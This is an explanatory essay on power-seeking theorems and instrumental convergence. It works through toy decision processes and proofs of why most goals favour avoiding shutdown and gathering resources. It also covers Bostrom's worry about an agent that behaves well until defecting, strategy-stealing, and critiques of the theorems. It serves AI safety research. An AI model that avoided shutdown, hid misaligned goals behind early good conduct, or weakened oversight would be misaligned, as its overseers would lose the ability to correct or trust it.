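# Power-seeking theorems and the strategy overlap between an aligned and an unaligned agent

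## What is being asked about the two agents?

Power-seeking theorems state that, in certain environments and for most goals an agent could have, the best way to pursue that goal is to keep options open and avoid shutdown. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved such theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their results formalized an older idea in AI safety, instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with many different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources.

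Some arguments about AI need a narrower claim about two particular agents, one that works for a group of humans and one whose goal conflicts with theirs. These arguments depend on how similarly the two would act while gathering money, computers and influence. An agent's accumulation path is the sequence of actions by which it gathers resources, options and influence before using them. Strategy overlap is the extent to which two agents' accumulation paths coincide. A theorem about most goals does not by itself determine how much overlap a given pair has.

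### A program with a bank account

Suppose a program runs an empty business account. It can earn money or switch itself off. Once it has money, it can pay for a clinic or a paperclip factory. This gives five possible situations: Start, Funded, Clinic, Factory and Off. The program can never leave the last three.

Researchers call a model like this a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states (the five situations), actions, and known probabilities for where each action leads from each state. Those probabilities depend on the present state and the action, not on how the agent got there. In the example, every action has one certain result. If the business failed one time in five, the probability of moving from Start to Funded would be 0.8, and the probability of staying at Start would be 0.2.

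The model doesn't have a goal yet. A reward function adds one by assigning each state a number for how valuable it is under the agent's goal. If Clinic gets 1 and every other state gets 0, the goal is a running clinic. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most total reward possible under the given reward function. The program can stay in Clinic forever, which would make a simple sum of its rewards infinite, so theorists usually count the reward at each step a little less than at the step before. With a factor of 0.9 per step, a program that earns first reaches Clinic after two steps and collects 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 8.1. Switching off would bring it 0, so it chooses to earn.

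If the reward of 1 moves from Clinic to Factory, the best first action is still to earn, and it is still worth 8.1. The two programs choose different actions only at Funded. Funded has a reward of 0 under both reward functions, so both programs go there only for the states they can reach from it. A program with its reward of 1 on Off instead shuts itself down at once.

If the humans who own the account want the clinic, the clinic program is an aligned agent, one that pursues what particular humans want. The factory program is then an unaligned agent, one whose final goal conflicts with what those humans want. The goals conflict because the same money cannot buy both buildings.

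### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

The general argument is older than the theorems. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". These include protecting themselves and acquiring resources. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a short talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if someone turns it off, so it gives a very low value to any action that lets this happen, and it will act to prevent it. It will also seek space, time, free energy and matter, because having more of these helps with almost any goal.

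Omohundro justified writing a goal as a set of numbers by relying on a theorem from economics, under which an agent is open to exploitation if it does not act as if it were maximising the expected value of some numerical scale. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel without ending up better off. He expected self-improving systems to find such faults in themselves and fix them where the repair did not take too many resources.

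The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more cautious in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he wrote that an agent loses little by leaving some of its beliefs inconsistent if it expects to meet no clever bookmakers or refuses to bet. Optimal policies are an idealisation of real agents, and the programs with the bank account are idealised in the same way.

Bostrom also gave the idea its standard wording. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that attaining several instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He discussed preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's thinking and technology, and acquiring resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file tax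 returns, which averts trouble that would get in the way of many other aims, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

The thesis allows exceptions because it covers "many" agents and a wide range of situations rather than all of them. Bostrom noted that an agent competing with others of similar power may not find it worthwhile to gather more, and that powerful rivals complicate the reasons for doing so in ways nobody fully understood.

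### Why compare two agents?

One reason to compare an aligned agent with an unaligned one is that humans may have to judge an AI by its conduct. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, begins with a traveller who finds giant metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. The traveller can infer that intelligent builders put them there, because so many purposes would call for moving energy efficiently. For the same reason, the cables are poor evidence of which purpose the builders had. The article's examples of goals that call for efficient transport of matter and energy include both making paperclips and building a flourishing civilisation of happy beings.

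Bostrom warned that an agent might promote human welfare for a time because that is the best way to achieve its actual goal. If it then expects to gain more by destroying humanity than by cooperating, its behaviour will change immediately. The more the strategies of an aligned and an unaligned agent overlap early on, the less an observer can learn from early good behaviour.

The other reason concerns who ends up controlling the future. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano, 2019) supposes that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. By a symmetry argument from Jessica Taylor, at least 99% of the universe's resources would then, in expectation, end up serving things humans like, but only if humans can gather influence as effectively as the AI does. If the AI grew faster than everyone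 else, its share would rise above 1%.

Christiano named that condition the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the distant future, a group of humans of comparable size has a corresponding strategy that would win them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible when its holders can decide later what to do with it. He included flexibility in the definition because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run. In the example, if the owners of the account are still torn between a clinic and a school, money in the bank is more flexible than a half-built clinic because it can still fund either one.

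The assumption looks most plausible for money. Christiano observed that an aligned AI can copy an unaligned AI's money-making strategy exactly, except that the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account, and he thought the same was true of most kinds of resource gathering. He was less sure about other kinds of influence. For example, a parliament with obscure rules might allow a manoeuvre that advances one set of values and that people with other values cannot imitate.

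Christiano did not think the assumption was strictly true. He conceded that no clean argument establishes it, and he listed eleven ways it could fail. He thought the most important was that humans might not manage to build aligned AI at all, in which case building a very smart AI would be a good plan for someone who wants paperclips but useless to everyone else. He still thought the assumption was a good approximation, plausible enough to use as a default while people look for cases where it fails.

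The assumption is also narrower than some uses of its name suggest. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, complained in the comments under Christiano's post that people, himself included, confuse the claim that humans can capture a similar amount of influence with the larger claim that this would lead to a good outcome. Humans could keep their 99% and still waste it. Christiano shared this worry and feared that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

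### Four claims that are easy to run together

Talk of agents "converging on the same strategy" can mean any of the following.

- *The majority claim*: most goals favour a certain step. Of the three goals in the example that reward exactly one end state, two make it best to earn.
- *The shared-step claim*: these two agents both take that step. The clinic program and the factory program both earn.
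- *The same-path claim*: these two agents follow the same accumulation path from beginning to end.
- *The matching claim*: these two agents gain similar amounts of influence, by means that correspond to each other but need not be identical.

The majority claim can be true while the shared-step claim is false. Earning is the better first step for two of the three goals, but the clinic program and the program that wants to be off still disagree about that step. Arbital gives the example of someone who treasures a particular oak. They will not cut it down for wood, and it is irrelevant that doing so would serve most of the other goals they might have had. Conversely, two programs that both want to be off share a first step that would be wrong for most goals.

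Sharing a step is also a much weaker condition than sharing a path. The five-state example hardly shows the difference, because its whole accumulation path is one step long. Suppose instead that earning takes ten steps, and that after the fifth the program must hold its savings in either cash or steel, which happens to be cheap. The factory program buys steel. The clinic program, whose owners are still deciding between a clinic and a school, keeps cash. Both go on accumulating, so a theorist who asked only whether they "gather resources" would see perfect agreement, even though they made different choices after the fifth step.

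That gap runs through the literature on instrumental convergence, and most of its writers acknowledged it. Bostrom says one can predict that an agent will pursue the convergent values, but "not the specific actions" by which it will do so. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) compared the situation to a game against a far stronger chess program, where you cannot predict its next move but can predict with great confidence that it will win. They described self-preservation and resource acquisition as large classes of strategies. Arbital likewise says that the best policies for making paperclips and for making diamonds "would not be identical", although both belong to the class that moves matter and energy efficiently. Two paths can both belong to a class that broad without sharing a single action.

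The same-path claim still has some merit. If one way of transporting energy is the most efficient, Arbital is probably right that it varies little between a maker of diamonds and a maker of paperclips. Greater skill can also make agents' strategies more alike. Two very strong chess engines are more likely to solve a given problem in the same way than two weak ones, whose quirks lead them to odd solutions. But the chess comparison is limited because both engines have the same goal of winning.

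The matching claim allows the two agents to take different paths. One program could trade shares while the other sold software, and both could finish with the same balance. Christiano's idea was that anyone with a good plan for shaping the distant future could turn it into a plan for gaining influence without fixing how that influence will be used. Even an aligned AI that understood nothing about its user should do no worse than one that looks for a strategy useful for a variety of long-term goals. Christiano said in the comments that he did not picture the aligned AI literally watching the unaligned one and repeating its moves. Wei Dai suggested "strategy matching" as a better name. Christiano replied that strategy-stealing does not usually involve actual stealing, only using a strategy that the other player could have used.

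Copying the unaligned agent's strategy exactly might serve the aligned agent badly. If the clinic program had followed the factory program into steel, it would have owned just as much metal but had much less freedom to decide later.

Whether an aligned AI can match an unaligned one is a separate question, and Wei Dai doubted that it can. Someone playing chess against a superhuman AI may know that it is taking the better positions and still be unable to do the same without handing every decision to a chess program of their own. He suspected that an AI that defers to its users' judgement would be in the same position against one that plans without them. Christiano sees closing that gap as the goal of alignment, which should produce a procedure that serves the user and works as well as the unaligned AI's. They disagree about how competent an AI can be under human direction, not about whether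 the two agents would make identical moves.

The theorems of Turner and colleagues concern the majority claim. When they write that optimal policies "tend to" take an action, they mean that the action is optimal for most reward functions. The prediction that an aligned and an unaligned AI would follow nearly identical paths until a late stage is the same-path claim, or something close to it. Christiano's argument about the 99% needs only the matching claim, so it could hold even if the two paths differed at every step. It would still fail if the paths coincided for nine steps out of ten but the tenth decided who held the influence.

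## What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

The majority claim uses two vague words, "power" and "most". Turner and colleagues defined both precisely, and with those definitions the central proof takes only a few lines.

### Two rooms and an off switch

The running example is a world with eight states, which we can picture as a robot moving through a building. The robot begins at Start, where it can go left, go right or shut down. Shutting down puts it in Off, which it can never leave. Going left takes it to an entrance, L0, and from there it can go to L1 or L2. Going right takes it to R0, and from there it can go to R1 or R2. In the right room, the robot can stay at either spot indefinitely or cross to the other. In the left room, it can stay at L1 or cross to L2, but from L2 it has to go to L1 on the next move. It can't return to Start from either room.

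This world has no rewards yet. To describe what the robot can do in it, Turner and colleagues used visit distributions. A visit distribution records how much time an agent following a given policy spends in each state, with later visits counting for less. A visit t steps from now has weight γ^t, where γ is the discount factor (0.9 in the bank account example). If the world involves chance, the distribution uses expected visits. Multiplying each state's total weight by its reward and adding up the results gives the policy's value. For example, the clinic program's value of 8.1 is the total weight of its visits to Clinic times a reward of 1.

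This bookkeeping separates the weights, which depend only on the world and the policy, from the rewards, which depend only on the goal. An agent's options at a state are the visit distributions it could produce from there. The robot has one option at Off. It has two at L1, because it can stay put or go back and forth between L1 and L2. It has three at R1, because it can stay, go back and forth, or cross to R2 and stay there.

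One of the three options at R1, going back and forth between R1 and R2, can't be the single best plan, since the robot would do better to stay at whichever spot has the higher reward. Turner and colleagues call such an option dominated, and some of their results ignore dominated options. Going back and forth in the left room is not dominated, because it is the best the robot can do there if L2 has the higher reward.

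### A formula for power

For the meaning of "power", Turner and colleagues borrowed a view from philosophy on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Write V*(s, γ) for the optimal value of a state s, which is the most discounted reward an agent can collect starting from s. This number measures how well the agent can achieve one goal, so its average over many reward functions measures how well it can achieve a range of them. Their measure, which they write in capitals, adjusts that average in two ways:

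POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over reward functions R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't control. The weights on all future steps, γ + γ² + γ³ + …, add up to γ/(1 − γ). The fraction divides by that sum to turn the total into an average per step, so POWER is on the same scale as a single reward.

To calculate it for the robot, draw each state's reward independently at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

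- *Off.* The robot collects the same reward at every future step. The average value of one random draw is 1/2, so the POWER of Off is 1/2.
- *R1.* From the next step on, the robot can be at whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward. The chance that both draws fall below x is x², so the chance that at least one exceeds x is 1 − x². Integrating this from 0 to 1 gives 1 − 1/3, so the POWER of R1 is 2/3.
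- *L1.* At the next step the robot can have the higher of the two rewards, worth 2/3 on average. At the step after that it has to be at L1, which is worth 1/2 on average, and the pattern then repeats. Since each step counts γ times as much as the one before it, the POWER of L1 is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). With γ = 0.9 this is about 0.59.

The entrances L0 and R0 have the same POWER as L1 and R1, because the same two spots are one step away. An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads to states with more POWER on average. Under these random rewards, going right therefore seeks more POWER than going left, and going left seeks more than shutting down. No state in this world could have more POWER than 8/9, the expected value of the highest of eight draws. A state would have that much only if an agent could jump from it to any of the eight states and stay there.

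POWER depends on more than the number of states an agent can reach. The robot can reach two spots from both L1 and R1, but POWER is lower at L1 because the robot can't stay at L2. An older measure called empowerment would rate L1 and R1 equally, because in a world without chance it equals the logarithm of the number of reachable states.

Turner and colleagues also proved that a step the agent can immediately undo changes POWER very little if the agent is patient. If the agent is sure to get from either of two states to the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 0.01.

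POWER assumes that the agent can find the best policy for any goal. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" acknowledges that this can give odd results. Some policy has you buying the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that you have the power to win the lottery. The paper suggests a variant of POWER that averages over the policies an agent knows how to find. By that standard, an agent can gain power just by learning more about its world.

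A more serious difficulty is that POWER depends on which reward functions go into the average. If the average includes only a reward function that gives 1 to Off and 0 to everything else, Off has the highest POWER of any state. A general claim that going right seeks power has to hold for more than one convenient choice of reward functions to average over.

### What counts as "most"?

To get such a claim, Turner and colleagues compared each reward function with the others in its orbit, which is the set of all reward functions you can get by shuffling which states receive which rewards. If one of eight states has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the orbit has eight members, one for each state that could have the 1.

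A claim holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members support it as contradict it. Each member counts once, and ties are ignored. The definition also covers probability distributions over reward functions, so it can be applied to POWER.

The table below covers two orbits for the robot's choice between left and right. Every state has a reward of 0 except one, which has a reward of 1 in the first orbit and −1 in the second. A tie means that both moves are optimal or neither is.

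| State with the special reward | Better move if it is 1 | Better move if it is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | tie | tie |
| L0 | left | right |
| L1 | left | right |
| L2 | left | tie |
| R0 | right | left |
| R1 | right | tie |
| R2 | right | tie |
| Off | tie | tie |

With the reward of 1, three members favour left and three favour right. With the reward of −1, the members favour right by two to one. The extra case favours right because a robot in the left room can't avoid L1 forever, while a robot in the right room can always avoid one of its two spots.

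Both counts satisfy the definition. "Most" is therefore weaker here than in ordinary English, since it allows a tie. It guarantees that right does at least as well as left for at least half of every orbit. Turner and colleagues also proved that the same guarantee doesn't hold for left, because in at least one orbit, such as the one with the −1, right beats left more often than the reverse.

### The proof by swapping

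The table covers only two of the infinitely many orbits. The proof handles them all at once by pairing up reward functions.

Let φ be the swap that exchanges the rewards of L0 and R0, of L1 and R1, and of L2 and R2, while Start and Off keep theirs. Now take any reward function R for which going left beats going right. Write Left(R) for the most the robot can collect by going left, Right(R) for the most it can collect by going right, and φR for the reward function after the swap. Then

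Right(φR) ≥ Left(R) > Right(R) ≥ Left(φR)

The first inequality holds because every path through the left room has a matching path through the right room, which passes through the same rewards after the swap as the left path did before it. The second is the assumption that left was better before the swap. The third holds because the left room now contains the right room's old rewards but has fewer paths through them. The swap doesn't change the value of shutting down, so if left was the best of the three moves before the swap, right is the best after it.

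The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one. Within an orbit, each reward function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many favour right as favour left.

This pairing doesn't work in the other direction. A reward of −1 on L1 favours right. Swapping moves the −1 to R1, but the robot can still avoid it by going right and staying at R2, so left and right tie. Some rewards therefore favour right without their swapped versions favouring left, because the right room has options that the left room lacks.

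The argument depends only on how the states connect and on counting every rearrangement of the rewards equally, not on survival, money or a wish for control. It leaves open whether such a count predicts what an actual agent will do.

### Keeping options open

Proposition 6.9 applies the same reasoning to any two actions at the same state, here called the wide action and the narrow action. The options after the wide action must contain a copy of the options after the narrow one, meaning that some swap of states in pairs turns every visit distribution available after the narrow action into one available after the wide action. The proposition then has two conclusions, and each needs one more condition.

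- If the agent can't get back to its present state after the narrow action, then for most distributions over reward functions the wide action leads to at least as much POWER.
- If the agent can reach the states that follow the two actions only by taking one of those actions (or an equivalent one) now, then for most reward functions the wide action is optimal whenever the narrow one is, or the two split the orbit no worse than evenly.

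Both conclusions hold for every discount factor from 0 to 1, so they cover both patient and impatient agents. They also hold when chance affects what happens, provided the probabilities match under the swap. In the building, going right is the wide action and going left is the narrow one.

Turner gave an everyday example on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI risk. Before a shopping trip, you could ring a friend to ask for a lift or to say that you hate them. The insult rules out the lift and leaves your other options unchanged, so for most goals it is no better than staying on good terms. The paper has a similar example of a robot crossing a room with a vase in it, where breaking the vase straight away only removes options.

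The requirement of an exact copy is hard to satisfy. If someone added a third spot to the left room, the right room would no longer contain a copy of it, and the proposition would no longer support going right. Turner described the condition on the podcast as "a pretty delicate graphical requirement". He suspected that a tiny change to the world should weaken the conclusion only slightly, but the proof does not show this.

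### Where patient agents end up

The paper's other main results need a less exact match, but they apply only to an agent that maximises its average reward per step over an endless future. The rewards it gets in the first million steps don't affect that average, so only the pattern it eventually settles into matters.

Turner and colleagues describe such a pattern by the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state. From Start, the robot has six possible patterns. It can spend all its time at L1, R1, R2 or Off, or split its time equally between the two spots in either room.

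Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of long-run patterns. It requires that the larger set contain a copy of the smaller one, as before, and that the states in these two sets not appear in any other pattern that could be the single best for some reward function. Under these conditions, for most reward functions, the larger set is at least as likely as the smaller set to contain an optimal pattern. The right room's patterns include a copy of the left room's, and Off is the only other pattern, so the theorem applies with the right room's patterns as the larger set. It would still apply if the route to the right room were ten times as long or full of dead ends, because the result depends only on the long-run patterns.

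Shutdown avoidance follows from Corollary 6.14, which covers an agent that maximises average reward and can reach at least two states where it could stay forever. For most reward functions, ending up elsewhere is optimal at least as often as staying in any given one of those states, such as shutdown. If there is a third such state, the opposite claim, that staying is optimal at least as often as ending up elsewhere, is false.

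In the building, we can take Off as the chosen state and return to the orbit with a single reward of 1. If the 1 is on L1, L2, R1 or R2, the robot should avoid Off. If it is on Off, the robot should shut down. If it is on Start, L0 or R0, the robot can collect it only once, which makes no difference to an endless average. So four placements of the reward favor avoiding Off, one favors shutting down, and three are ties.

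The corollary concerns where agents stay, so it doesn't rule out a robot crossing the centre of a room thousands of times without ever settling there. The off state has no exit, so an agent that should end up elsewhere must never enter it. This is why a result about long-run patterns also applies to avoiding shutdown.

The paper applies this to the video game Pac-Man, without its usual scoring. If the player goes left, a ghost catches them and the game goes straight to a final screen. Other directions leave thousands of long-run patterns available. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though hardly any of them resemble the real score.

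Filan pointed out that if every game ends on the same blank screen, however well the player did, the variety of possible endings disappears, and so does the argument for staying alive. Turner agreed that in this version agents that maximise average reward would have no general tendency to avoid the ghost. Filan thought this made such agents a poor model of how smart agents would behave. Turner agreed and suggested looking at agents that discount the future slightly, but Corollary 6.14 doesn't cover those agents. The paper shows that if an action seeks strictly more POWER when γ equals 1, it still does so when γ is close enough to 1. It leaves to future work whether the results about optimal actions also carry over.

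### Two gaps between the theorems and the title

Turner and colleagues proved that the action leading to more POWER is not always optimal for most goals. In one of their examples, with random rewards between 0 and 1, one action leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with POWER of 2/3. The first action is nevertheless optimal with a probability of only 1/3.

Turner explained on AXRP how this can happen. In his example, you can teleport anywhere on Earth except one location, and spending an extra moment on an upgrade would add that location. The upgrade increases your power, but you should skip it unless you want to go to the missing location, because otherwise it only delays you.

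If two actions lead to separate sets of long-run patterns, and one set contains a copy of the other, then the action leading to the larger set tends both to seek POWER and to be optimal for average reward. Turner and colleagues thought such choices were fairly common in worlds where some actions are irreversible.

The other gap concerns resources. In the paper's discussion, Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". This is the sentence closest to the popular fear about AI, but none of the theorems proves it. The model has only one agent, and any other people or machines are part of how the world responds to that agent's actions. Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to take it from others.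 They also said that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

### Agents that are not optimal

Real systems are rarely optimal, so a theorem about optimal policies might not apply to any of them. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the swapping argument does not depend on optimality.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" covers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function or a number on a dial, and produces a choice. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if a single rearrangement changes every setting that makes it more likely to choose from A into one that makes it more likely to choose from B. The rearrangement pairs each setting of the first kind with a different setting of the second kind. So in any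 orbit, meaning all the rearrangements of a given setting, at least as many settings make B the more likely choice as make A the more likely choice.

The simplest example has three outcomes for Pac-Man: being eaten by a ghost, reaching a cherry and reaching an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. An agent that picks the outcome with the highest value chooses a fruit in four of them and the ghost in two.

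An agent that always picks the outcome with the *lowest* value also chooses a fruit in four of the six orders. It still tends to stay alive, because there are more ways to do badly alive than dead. A satisficer, which chooses at random among outcomes that are good enough, shows a weaker form of the pattern. If any value of at least 3 is good enough, a fruit is more likely than the ghost in two orders and equally likely in the other four.

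Turner and Tadepalli proved similar results for agents that choose better outcomes with higher probability, agents that pick the best of a few random samples, and agents that choose at random from the top few percent of outcomes. An agent that chooses the ghost whatever its setting is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The result also depends on what the setting controls. "Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" illustrates this with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player begins with five possible moves. Suppose only climbing down a ladder avoids death. If the setting assigns a value to each move and the agent takes the highest-valued one, under most settings it will choose one of the other four and die. If the setting instead assigns values to later outcomes, most settings make it best to climb down, because most outcomes can be reached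 only that way.

Training can also fail to be retargetable because it doesn't work well enough. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never managed to pick up the first key in this game. If it were rewarded for the items it held at the end of the game, changing the rewards for swords and torches would make no difference, because it would never get far enough to earn them. Go-Explore, a later method that explores the game much better, could respond to the change. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, and will therefore produce systems with stronger tendencies to seek power.

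### From half to nearly all

A guarantee for at least half of every orbit is weak. Turner and colleagues asked whether a larger advantage in options would give a stronger guarantee, and Turner and Tadepalli later proved that it does.

Suppose the larger set of outcomes, B, contains n copies of the smaller set, A. This means that there are n different swaps, each of which carries A onto one of the copies and leaves the other copies where they are. Take a member of an orbit that favours A. Each of the n swaps turns it into a member that favours B, and all the members produced in this way are different. So if k members favour A, at least nk favour B. Among the members that favour either set, the share favouring B is at least

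nk/(k + nk) = n/(n + 1)

Ties don't count against B, so B does at least as well as A in at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit.

With one copy, this is the old guarantee of one half. In the building, the robot can stay forever in Off or in any of three other states, L1, R1 and R2, so n = 3 and avoiding shutdown is optimal for average reward in at least three quarters of every orbit. The figure is the same in a version of Montezuma's Revenge where every item has a positive value. A player that stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing. A player that leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet, and these are three copies of the outcome with the key. Leaving is therefore at least as likely as staying in three quarters of each orbit, for a player that maximises the value of what it holds.

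Turner had stated the bound informally in an earlier blog post, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*. In one of its examples, dying leads to 2 possible end states and staying alive leads to 51. Only 25 whole copies of the smaller set fit into the larger, so the guaranteed share is 25/26, though Turner conjectured that the true bound is the slightly higher 51/53. In the real world, where there are trillions of things to do while alive and very few after shutdown, he expected nearly every rearrangement to favour survival. A bound of this kind could mean that only one in a million reward functions makes it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

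These large fractions are fractions of an orbit, and each applies to one comparison. Combining them doesn't automatically give a prediction about a long series of choices.

### Turner's later warning

Turner at first drew strong conclusions from this work. In the introduction to his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

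A year later he added a warning, dated 16 May 2023, to the top of *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*. He called the post beautiful and correct in its narrow technical claims, but "practically irrelevant to alignment". His reasons were that real policies are not optimal and that reward functions are not goals.

In the theorems, a reward function is the agent's goal. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI systems, the training program instead uses the reward function to calculate a reward for what the system did, then adjusts the numbers inside the system so that some kinds of behaviour become more likely. The trained system need not have the reward as its goal, or even represent it. Suppose developers reward a bookkeeping program whenever a clinic's accounts balance. The program might learn to check every receipt, or it might learn to delete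 entries that don't match. Both habits earn the same reward during training, and the reward function alone doesn't determine which one the program will have when it handles new accounts.

The warning doesn't affect the proofs, but it does mean that "most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown" does not imply that most systems trained with rewards will avoid shutdown. The warning applies less to the work on retargetability, which doesn't require a trained system to pursue its reward. It requires only that rearranging the rewards during training changes what the system brings about in the way the swaps require. For advanced systems, Turner and Tadepalli supported this with an analogy. Changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change what they care about, and different rewards might likewise train different goals into an AI. They presented this idea as speculation, and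 their prediction that advanced training will tend to produce power-seeking systems depends on it.

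## What does a fact about most goals say about two given agents?

The robot in the two-room building acts on its own reward function, whatever is optimal for the other reward functions in the orbit. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrated this with a reward of 3 for Off, 2 for each of L1 and L2, 1 for each of R1 and R2, and 0 for Start, L0 and R0. This robot shuts itself down, because it then collects 3 at every later step and no spot in either room gives more than 2.

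Staying on is better for the robot under most rearrangements of the same eight numbers. For example, a patient robot goes right if the 3 trades places with the 1 at R2, and left if the 3 trades places with the 2 at L1. For a robot that maximises its average reward, avoiding shutdown is strictly better in 1,210 of the 1,680 different arrangements, shutting down is strictly better in 321, and the other 149 are ties. Thorstad's robot shuts down despite this majority of nearly four to one.

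Thorstad calls facts about rearranged rewards "motivationally inert", because an agent maximises its own values, not a shuffled version of them. Clark (2026) also reads the theorems as describing tendencies across goals, "not facts about any fixed agent", even though he argues in *The Veto Variable* that many capable agents would have reason to weaken human oversight.

Turner and colleagues point out that their main results apply to individual reward functions as well as to probability distributions over them. But when applied to a single reward function, a result describes that function's orbit. It describes the function itself only if the orbit has one member, which happens only when every state has the same reward and the agent is therefore indifferent to what it does.

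### Could the agent easily have been different?

The count might still matter if it showed how likely a robot is to avoid shutdown. Suppose the robot that shuts down could easily have ended up with any other arrangement of its rewards. A developer who trained many such robots should then expect most of them to avoid shutdown. Thorstad thinks this is the most natural way to understand the worry, and he rejects it.

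His counterexample is a man who can help an old lady across the street or rob her. The man values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a man who thinks robbery is mildly good and helping is terrible, but that doesn't mean the first man nearly ended up with those values. His upbringing and capacity to learn made them unlikely. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives four actions, and most ways of assigning the four values to them rank a crime highest, but having more crimes available doesn't make the man more likely to be a criminal.

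This is persuasive for an agent whose training went reasonably well. Thorstad says that a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect training to learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. But comparing an aligned agent with an unaligned one assumes that something went wrong with the unaligned agent's goal. Someone who knows nothing else about that goal may see no option but to count the possible goals.

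### Dreamland

Another of Thorstad's examples shows how unreliable the count can be. He replaces the off state with Dreamland, a network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Once inside, the agent can stay in its current state or move to any other state in the network in a single step. Each state is a harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep.

Three of these states are enough to contain a copy of the right room, with one standing in for the entrance and the others for R1 and R2. Proposition 6.9, the result about keeping options open, then favours Dreamland over either room, however patient the robot is. The orbit with a single reward of 1 shows the same reversal. For a robot that maximises average reward, the count there was four to one for the rooms over Off, but it is ten to four for Dreamland over the rooms if Dreamland has ten states.

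Thorstad argues that either available answer creates a problem for defenders of the theorems. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers could remove the danger by teaching their systems about Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that one way of counting sheep is much like another, and would value Dreamland about as much as a single off state. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second answer, but it undermines the original argument. If an agent treats a large network like a single state, then we can infer little about whether agents will avoid shutdown from a model that represents it as a single state.

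A defender could make the second answer precise by requiring every state in Dreamland to have the same reward. Dreamland would then count only once, and most goals would again favor the rooms. That requirement may well be sensible, but it is an assumption about which goals agents are likely to have, and it doesn't follow from the theorems. Filan's blank-screen version of Pac-Man raised the same problem from the opposite direction.

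Dreamland also shows that what is best for most goals doesn't determine what two given agents will do. In the bank account example, earning was the best first step for two of the three goals that reward a single end state. If ten dream states replace Off, earning is best for only two of twelve such goals, so the majority reverses. The clinic and factory programs still earn, because neither values any of the dream states.

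### Two agents at one fork

Suppose we did know the right way to count goals. Two agents face the same choice between two actions, and a share p of goals favours one of the actions, where p is at least 1/2. For simplicity, assume that no goal ranks the two actions equally.

If each agent's goal is an independent random draw, both take the favoured action with probability p² and both take the other with probability (1 − p)². The probability that they agree is therefore

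p² + (1 − p)²

The draws might not be independent. Two programs from the same company might have similar goals, and a saboteur's goal might depend on what its victim wants. Each agent takes the unpopular action with probability 1 − p, so the probability that at least one of them does is at most 2(1 − p). That leaves a probability of at least

1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1

that both take the popular one. Agreement really is this low if the two agents never take the unpopular action together.

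| Share of goals favouring the action (p) | Agreement if the draws are independent | Guaranteed agreement if they may be correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3/4 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 80% |

The single swap of rewards used in the basic theorems proves only the top row. Two independent agents would then agree no more than half the time, and a correlated pair might never agree. For example, if each action leads to one outcome and the second agent's preferences are the reverse of the first's, they will always choose differently.

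The guaranteed agreement rises quickly as the majority grows. Turner and Tadepalli proved a majority of n/(n + 1) for n copies, which makes the guaranteed agreement (n − 1)/(n + 1). Three copies give the middle row of the table, and nine give the bottom row.

Two robots can agree on whether to shut down and still make different moves. Five placements of the single reward of 1 determine whether a robot should shut down. Two favour going left, two favour going right and one favours Off. If two robots draw independently from these five, they agree on whether to shut down 68% of the time. They make the same move only 36% of the time, because two robots that both stay on may go to different rooms.

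All of these figures assume that every arrangement of the rewards is equally likely. The assumption holds if each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that in practice designers may be more likely to specify some arrangements than others.

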